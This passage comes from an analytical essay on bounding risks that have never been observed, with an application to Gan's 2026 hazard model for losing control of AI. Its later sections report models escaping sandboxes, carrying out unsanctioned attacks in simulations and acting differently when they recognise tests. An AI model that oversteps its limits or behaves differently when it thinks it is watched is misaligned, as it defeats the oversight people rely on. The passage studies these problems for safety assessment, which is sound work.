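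| Four steps of half a unit | 950, then 650 three times | 2,900 |

This saving carries a risk because the operator collects the later exposure at higher levels, where the bound still allows a hazard of 0.01 a year. At that hazard, we would expect six or seven events in 650 system-years. The plan works only if no event occurs, and a single event at the highest level would raise the 3 in the bound to 4.7. The calculation also treats 950 systems running for a year as equivalent to 11,400 systems running for a month, which is wrong if the hazard rises as systems age.

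Aviation has long used a similar idea. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might amount to only 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may fly 100 million times or more. At first, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and each period without failures then supports the next, larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping. These schemes mainly extend the amount of exposure. If conditions also become more dangerous from one stage to the next, the operator needs a limit on the slope as well.

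### What software does with a record of zeros

A statistics package may still return a table of coefficients for a record with no events. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, show that a model for counts, such as Poisson regression, has no finite best fit when some weighted combination of the covariates, including the intercept, is zero wherever events occurred, never positive where none occurred, and negative at least once. A record with no events always meets this condition, because the intercept multiplied by −1 is negative for every observation.

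When no event has been observed, the likelihood has no maximum, so the software keeps increasing it until the improvement is too small to register. With Newton's method, a standard algorithm, each step changes only the intercept of a log-linear Poisson model, lowering it by exactly 1. After 20 steps, every fitted hazard has shrunk by a factor of almost 500 million, and the reported slope is still its starting value. Eck and Geyer (2018), in *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families*, call standard output in such cases "completely invalid" and add that most packages check for the problem badly or not at all.

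Correia and colleagues prefer to drop the observations that make a coefficient's estimate infinite and fit the model to the rest, but when no event has been observed, that would remove the whole data set. In *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, Geyer (2009) proposes one-sided intervals that show how close to infinity a coefficient may be. For a hazard at an observed covariate level, such an interval shows how far above zero the hazard may be, and the simplest case is the bound 3/E.

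A Cox model cannot estimate a slope when no failures have been observed, because its partial likelihood is a product over failures and so equals 1 for every slope. Even with a few failures, the partial likelihood can keep increasing without reaching a maximum, for instance when every failure is in one of two groups. Yoneoka and Saito (2015), in *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data*, explain that the likelihood then converges while the coefficient goes to infinity.

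The usual remedy is a penalty devised by the statistician David Firth, which adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. This matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. *Using threshold Cox models to estimate change points in exposure-response relationships* applies the penalty in a study of the lung disease silicosis in which more than 99 percent of the records were censored. *On estimation for accelerated failure time models* reports that a similar penalty works for those models too.

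A finite estimate may still carry little information. In *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients that recorded few deaths, the penalised hazard ratio for tuberculosis status was 7.6, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 1,041.

With no events, the penalty produces the whole estimate. For a log-linear Poisson model with two observed levels, the expected count in the penalised fit is exactly half an event at each level, whatever the exposures. If systems ran for 900 years at level 3 and 100 years at level 4, the fitted hazards are 0.5/900 and 0.5/100 a year. The hazard then appears to rise ninefold per level, which extrapolates to 0.41 a year at level 6. If the exposures were the other way round, the hazard would appear to fall ninefold per level, to 0.000007 a year at level 6. The two estimates for level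 6 differ by a factor of 59,000, although no system failed in either case.

### Bayesian estimates at the new value

A Bayesian analysis with a proper prior always gives a finite answer, but when no events have been observed, the choice of prior matters even within the observed covariate range. For the contrast agent, priors commonly called noninformative give 95 percent upper limits on the risk that range from almost zero to 1.8 percent. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on experience with the old agent, which gives a limit of 0.11 percent.

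Outside the observed range, the hazard estimate depends mainly on the prior for the slope. If all the exposure is at level 4, the probability of observing no events depends on the hazard at level 4 and not on the slope. The record therefore does not change an analyst's beliefs about the slope if the prior treats the two as independent. For example, if the prior for the hazard at level 4 is flat and no events occur in 1,000 system-years, the posterior mean there is 0.001 a year. If the analyst's central guess is that the hazard triples with each level, with a 95 percent range from no growth to ninefold growth per level, the posterior mean at level 6 is 0.017 a year. Widening the range to factors between a third and 27 raises that mean to 0.11 a year, although the record provides no evidence for one range over the other.

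Event-free exposure at several levels changes beliefs about the slope, but the direction depends on the prior. If the prior treats the slope as independent of the hazard at the lowest level, the absence of events at higher levels favours a flatter slope. If it instead treats the slope as independent of the hazard at the new level, the same data favour a steeper slope, for the reason given in the proof.

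*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that assumptions about the prior can make conclusions dangerously unsound when there are few or no failures. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst states only a few defensible beliefs and the method finds the worst-case prior consistent with them. The analyst doesn't have to invent a full prior, but still needs some belief that connects new conditions to the old ones before drawing a conclusion about the new ones.

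### When the hazard cannot rise

The simplest such belief is that the hazard at the new value is no higher than at the old one. Then B is zero, exp(Bd) is 1, and the 3/E bound still applies. This is reasonable when the new conditions are milder in every way that affects the hazard. Ladbury (2007), in *Statistical Properties of SEE Rate Calculation*, bounds the rate of radiation faults in spacecraft electronics by dividing 2.9957 by the number of ions per unit area at the most strongly ionising level tested. If weaker radiation causes no more faults, the bound also holds at every lower level.

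Often the analyst thinks the new conditions are no worse than the old ones but is not certain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and will drive in the same city in summer. In their example, 14 percent of driving scenarios are adverse in winter and 9 percent in summer. They take this as grounds for 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80 percent confidence that the failure probability in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 per scenario, and ask how confident one can be that the summer probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

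After 200 summer scenarios without failure, conservative Bayesian inference gives a confidence of 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises it to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. If summer were certain to be no more hazardous than winter, each winter scenario would be at least as strong a test as a summer one. The 10 percent doubt about this removes most of the value of the winter record. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the analyst's prior beliefs limit the confidence it can produce.

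## Judging hazard estimates for AI capability levels never deployed

In 2026 the economist Li Gan published hazard curves for an AI catastrophe at capability levels that no developer has yet deployed. Nobody can test these curves against data, because the capability levels lie outside the observed covariate range and the catastrophe has never happened. An analyst can still trace each estimate to the assumption behind it and work out how much the estimate changes under a different assumption.

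### Gan's hazard model

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between two milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A capability index F runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard per month is

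hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × exp(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in the world for a month. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It equals k(F) per unit of capability gained, multiplied by the units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of log 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the hazard.

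The two terms respond differently to speed. Without safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard over the whole range is

H = (sum over F of h(F) × months spent at F) + (sum over F of k(F))

Spending longer at every level increases the first sum and leaves the second unchanged, so a steady slowdown reduces danger only if safety research makes good use of the extra time. Gan considers a rule that delays the second milestone by a year by reserving compute for customers and safety research. If safety research produces nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. The pause helps because compute keeps growing during it, so the company afterwards passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster.

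The factor exp(−S) reflects a proportional hazards assumption, which is that knowledge gained on an early model lowers the hazard of every later model by the same percentage. Nobody has measured whether this is true. Gan also tries a version in which half the knowledge loses its value by the end of the range.

### Judgments and functional form

Gan takes numbers for the formula from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The example determines only part of the curve.

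| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the milestones at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Probability under a government cap on risk | about 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of the hazard with capability | exponential | Gan |
| Share of the hazard in the upper half of the range | three quarters | Gan |
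| Share of the hazard that comes from h(F) | one half | Gan |
| Time for compute to double | 6 months | Gan |

The judgments are tentative. The AI Futures Project describes itself as highly uncertain and offers the figures "for the sake of example", as conclusions that imaginary risk assessors might reach. Gan says the numbers in the scenario built on them "are not estimates" but show what the example's judgments imply.

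The 75 percent determines a single quantity, the total cumulative hazard, which is −log(0.25) = 1.386. It does not determine how that total is distributed between F = 0 and F = 1. Gan spreads it with an exponential curve, so that the hazard per unit of capability is

b × exp(cF)

On such a curve, the upper half of the range has exp(c/2) times as much hazard as the lower half. Assigning three quarters of the total hazard to the upper half makes that ratio 3, so c = 2 log 3 = 2.197. The total of 1.386 then gives b = 0.381. This one assumed share therefore makes the hazard per unit of capability rise ninefold across the range, from 0.38 to 3.43.

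Gan states in a companion paper on competition between AI companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), that this share fixes the shape of the hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on pauses agreed between countries, labels every input as a target, an assumption or a fitted value. The AI Futures Project gives some support for a rising curve, since it expects that the early stages might carry less risk than the later ones, but it does not say how much less.

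The hazard per month rises much more than ninefold because development also accelerates. In the scenario, compute keeps growing and better models speed up research, so progress becomes 28 times faster. Together, the ninefold and 28-fold increases raise the hazard from 0.0047 a month at the first milestone to 1.20 a month at the second, a rate at which catastrophe would be 70 percent likely within a month. Capability passes the halfway point at month 15.1, and three quarters of the danger falls in the three months after that.

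These figures already account for the safety knowledge that the company accumulates along the way. Gan chooses h and k so that the model produces the exponential curve once that knowledge is included. Because the curve is an input to the model, their agreement is not evidence for either.

### What the reruns at lower risk show

Gan notes that other forecasters put the danger well below 75 percent. One group estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan therefore repeats the paper's main calculation at 25, 10 and 5 percent.

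That four-step calculation tests whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a 12-month limit on delay.

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model's h(1) would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap of 0.0492.
2. S must therefore reach at least log 57, or about 4.05.
3. With all compute in safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months.
4. The regulator has 18 + 12 = 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value, or no policy can keep both promises.

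Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Under this policy, the company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path while still putting all spare compute into safety research.

In the reruns, the two results stay at 0.57 and 0.69, but the cap falls from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018 because Gan lowers it in proportion to the hazard. The ratio of 57 in the first step is therefore the same every time. The reruns show that the results do not depend on the height of the curve, provided the cap moves with it. Gan does not study a cap that stays at 0.0492 while the hazard falls, which would be much easier to meet.

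All three reruns keep the exponential shape, so they don't test it. If the same 1.386 were spread evenly over the range, with the productivity of safety research refitted and the cap left at 0.0492, the first result would fall from 0.57 to 0.43. If a regulator could rule out only productivities below half the fitted value, the joint promise would be impossible under the exponential curve but might be possible under the flat one.

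The results of the paper on competition are more sensitive to the height. The paper attributes fast development partly to the contest for commercial leadership and partly to each company bearing only a share of the danger it creates. With the height at 75 percent, removing the contest before the other cause closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing companies and companies under a common limit. At 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, the model fails because no strength of competition reproduces the research effort that Gan assumes.

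### If the first half of the range passes safely

The shape of the hazard curve matters most to someone who has come part of the way without a catastrophe and wants to know the risk of continuing. Suppose the companies pass F = 0.5 safely and the total cumulative hazard is fixed at 1.386.

On a flat curve, half of the total cumulative hazard remains, so the remaining risk is 1 − exp(−0.693), or 50 percent. On Gan's exponential curve, three quarters remains, so the risk is 1 − exp(−1.040), or about 65 percent.

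The safe passage is also slight evidence for the exponential curve, which has more danger ahead. The probability of safe passage was exp(−0.693) = 0.50 on the flat curve and exp(−0.347) = 0.71 on the exponential one, a likelihood ratio of 1.41 to 1. The pattern continues with two steeper curves.

| Hazard per unit of capability | Monthly hazard, first to last | Probability of a safe first half | Risk in the second half |
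|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.017 to 0.48 | 50% | 50% |
| Exponential, three quarters in the upper half | 0.0047 to 1.20 | 71% | 65% |
| Exponential, nine tenths in the upper half | 0.0009 to 2.15 | 87% | 71% |
| Zero up to the midpoint, then flat | 0 to 0.97 | 100% | 75% |

*Every curve has a total cumulative hazard of 1.386. Monthly figures use Gan's full-speed path*

Even under the flat curve, the monthly hazard rises 28-fold, because capability increases faster towards the end. Counting months would also mislead an observer about how much of the danger was over. On Gan's path, the safe first half takes 15.1 of the 18 months. The 3/E bound from those months is 0.20 a month, only a sixth of the exponential curve's final hazard.

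The figure of 1.41 depends entirely on fixing the total hazard. When the total is fixed, a curve with less hazard in the first half must have more in the second, so surviving the first half favours curves that place more of the hazard later. If the analyst instead gives both curves the same first-half hazard, 0.347, surviving the first half is equally likely under each. The record then favours neither curve, although the remaining risk is 29 percent under the flat curve and 65 percent under the exponential one.

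Usually the total is uncertain too, and a clean record is then somewhat reassuring. Suppose the probability of catastrophe over the whole range is either 75 or 25 percent, and the analyst initially thinks these equally likely. A safe first half is evidence for the lower figure. On the flat curve, it reduces the estimated risk of the second half from 32 to 27 percent. On the exponential curve, it reduces the estimate only from 42 to 39 percent, because less of the risk falls in the first half.

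A similar choice about what to hold fixed reverses one of Gan's own policy results. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value implies, the cap on monthly hazard raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent when Gan rescales the curve to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. When Gan instead keeps h and k unchanged, the full-speed risk is 94 percent and the cap lowers it to 88 percent. Readers of a claim that a policy raises or lowers risk should check whether the modeller held the full-speed risk or the parameters fixed.

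### How measured rates move between model generations

No data exist on the catastrophe itself, but developers and governments test successive models on related behaviour. These tests at least show how quickly a rate can change from one generation to the next.

The largest recent jump is in hacking. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the British government institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, without human help or a route that the designers had planted.

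The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer."

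A jump from no successes to only successes is hard to reconcile with any curve that limits growth to a modest factor per generation. A flat curve or a gently sloping linear or power curve cannot produce it. A steep S-shaped curve or a sudden step can, but two generations are too few to tell them apart.

Part of the jump may come from the scoring, because a run counts only if the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack requires 32 steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently. Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 percent then raises the success rate of the whole attack from 3 to 72 percent.

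Results on an easier, 32-step cyber range from the AI Security Institute include both the average number of steps completed and how often a model finished the whole range. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, a moderate improvement, and was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Graded tests of the two OpenAI models also show a less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty.

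| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

*Share of challenges solved*

Success grew by a factor of 2 to 4.5 at the first three levels, but the results at the fourth are still all zero. Results from the same two models therefore support a gradual curve, a sudden jump or no change, depending on which task is used to represent the danger.

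Models' behavior in tests does not consistently improve or worsen as their capabilities increase. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 reached outside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, at a rate of 39 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newer model was also better at finding security flaws. By contrast, the AI Security Institute found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

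The fall at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with any form in which the hazard can only rise with capability, including the monotone bounds described earlier. Gan's formula allows a fall, because S can grow faster than h(F). But a thirteenfold fall requires S to increase by about 2.5 even if capability does not change. At the scenario's fitted rate of 0.086 a month, that would take more than two years, much longer than the interval between the two models. If sandbox behaviour is representative, safety work is not a single quantity that grows steadily and protects against all dangers equally. Developers can train away a specific behaviour quickly, but this does not show that they have reduced other dangers by the same factor.

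The cyber range measures whether a model can carry out an attack when asked, and the sandbox tests measure how often a model oversteps its limits in artificial situations. None of these rates is a catastrophe hazard, because losing control of AI would require a capable model that acts against its developers' intentions, an opportunity, and the failure of any defences in place. The tests also count successes per attempt, and nobody knows how many such attempts correspond to a month of real use.

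### The argument for relying on a clean record

People who find the record informative can point out that each generation of models differs from the last by a limited amount, that scores on graded tests mostly rise by small factors, and that developers learn from one model before releasing the next. They can argue that if models have run at today's level for a long time without a disaster, a slightly more capable model should not be far more dangerous.

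The argument combines the upper bound for zero events with a limit on how fast the hazard grows. Suppose 1,000 system-years pass without an event, which gives a bound of about 0.003 a year. Suppose also that the hazard grows by at most a factor of 4.5 per generation, the largest increase in Irregular's table. The bound is then about 0.014 a year one generation up and 0.06 two generations up.

The argument depends on the factor, but the evidence for the factor comes from quantities other than the catastrophe hazard. Using it requires assuming that the catastrophe hazard grows no faster than success on graded hacking tasks. The 32-step example gives reason to doubt this, since a catastrophe that requires many steps in a row to succeed can become much more likely when the success rate of each step rises only a little. The argument also assumes that the next model would fail through the same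 mechanisms as the current ones, under similar safeguards and with similar access to the world.

Extrapolating smooth trends has recently given poor forecasts even of capability. The AI Security Institute tracks how long the hacking tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the projections. A smooth trend can still have the wrong slope, which matters because estimating the hazard on a future date requires a capability forecast as well as a hazard curve.

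### Thresholds and changed behaviour

The opposing view is that the relationship between hazards at one capability level and the next can change abruptly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, contrasts a simple model of such a change with risk assessment that assumes smooth scaling. While a control parameter, which might be training compute, is below a critical value, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Once the parameter exceeds that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to another state, where the loss can be very large. Perrier concludes that estimating the probability of an extreme loss amounts to estimating the probability of crossing the critical value.

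If there is a critical capability level, experience below it shows only that it is higher than the levels already deployed. A million system-years just below it provide no more information about where it is than one system-year does, so the bound of 3/E does not apply to the next level.

Perrier's paper assumes that AI systems have such a threshold and gives no evidence for it. Its worked example does not quite fit the description, because the loss grows from zero as the square root of the distance past the critical value. The loss starts small, so there would be some warning.

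An unknown threshold can be treated as one more hazard curve. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that a threshold lies between F = 0 and F = 1, with every position equally likely. If the first half of the range proves safe, the chance that the threshold lies in the second half is 0.375/0.625, or 60 percent, which is between the results for the flat and exponential curves. The chance of crossing it in the next tenth of the range is 12 percent, up from 7.5 percent at the start. Believing in a threshold therefore does not by itself imply a much higher estimate than the smooth curves give. But the estimate depends on where the analyst thinks the threshold could be, and a longer safe record at the same level does not lower it.

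The link can also break if a model behaves differently once it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators who looked at the model's internal activity found that in 43 percent of transcripts it treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

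This is a positivity problem in a covariate that most hazard models omit: whether the AI believes it is being tested. If a capable AI always recognises tests, the test record contains no observations of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. To hide an unchanged rate of 39 percent in the sandbox results, awareness of testing would have had to suppress the behaviour in about 92 percent of scenarios. The audit figure comes from a different set of situations, so it cannot settle whether that happened.

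Critics who object that a model may behave differently when it detects a test also have to assume that it would act worse when it believes the stakes are real. If it behaves the same either way, detecting the test doesn't bias the results. Developers can investigate this by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested or making tests more realistic, then comparing the rates of harmful behaviour.

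### What staged deployment would add

Under staged deployment, a developer releases each new capability level to a few users, monitors them closely, and collects data before releasing the next. The main benefit is that the analyst has data nearer to the next level and extrapolates over one small step instead of half the range. The new data may also show that some of the curves that give similar estimates for today's models are wrong. Real use also reduces the dependence on artificial tests, provided that the AI model cannot distinguish the monitored stage from full release.

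One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would have a similar effect. Companies would have to wait nine months after finishing a model's training before using it for AI research, so the public would probably be using each model before it helped build the next one.

The amount of experience needed is a serious obstacle. The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting each company to a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. Confirming such a rate with 95 percent confidence, from a record without catastrophes alone, would take 300 company-months at a constant level of capability. Three companies would need more than eight years, whereas the full-speed scenario covers the entire range in 18 months. Running more copies of a model does not shorten the time needed if the copies share a flaw that would appear in all of them at once.

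Waiting at a level also adds risk, because the deployed models remain dangerous while the developer watches them. In Gan's scenario, a month without progress adds about 0.2 percent to the probability of catastrophe at the start of the range, 5 percent at the midpoint and 45 percent just before the end. Early in the range, the safety knowledge gained in that month far outweighs the added exposure. At the usual level of safety research, the benefit of an extra month stops outweighing the added risk at month 15.9. These figures depend on the exponential curve, but with any curve that rises steeply, observation adds the most risk where it would be most informative.

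Analysts also cannot safely wait to observe a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project argues that assessments have to look forward, because evaluation after the fact does not work when a single failure is irreversible. During staged deployment, analysts therefore have to rely on lesser incidents, such as a model trying to gain access it was not given. These are frequent enough to show whether their rate rises smoothly or jumps. To estimate the catastrophe hazard from them, analysts must assume what fraction would grow into catastrophes, and that fraction may change with capability.

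The stages also need to vary in design, so that capability and safeguards do not always rise together, as they did in the earlier example of four systems. A developer can vary the safeguards within a stage, under controlled conditions and at a capability level where failures are still recoverable. That would show how much the safeguards contribute at that level, but estimating the hazard at the next level would still require assuming that they keep working.
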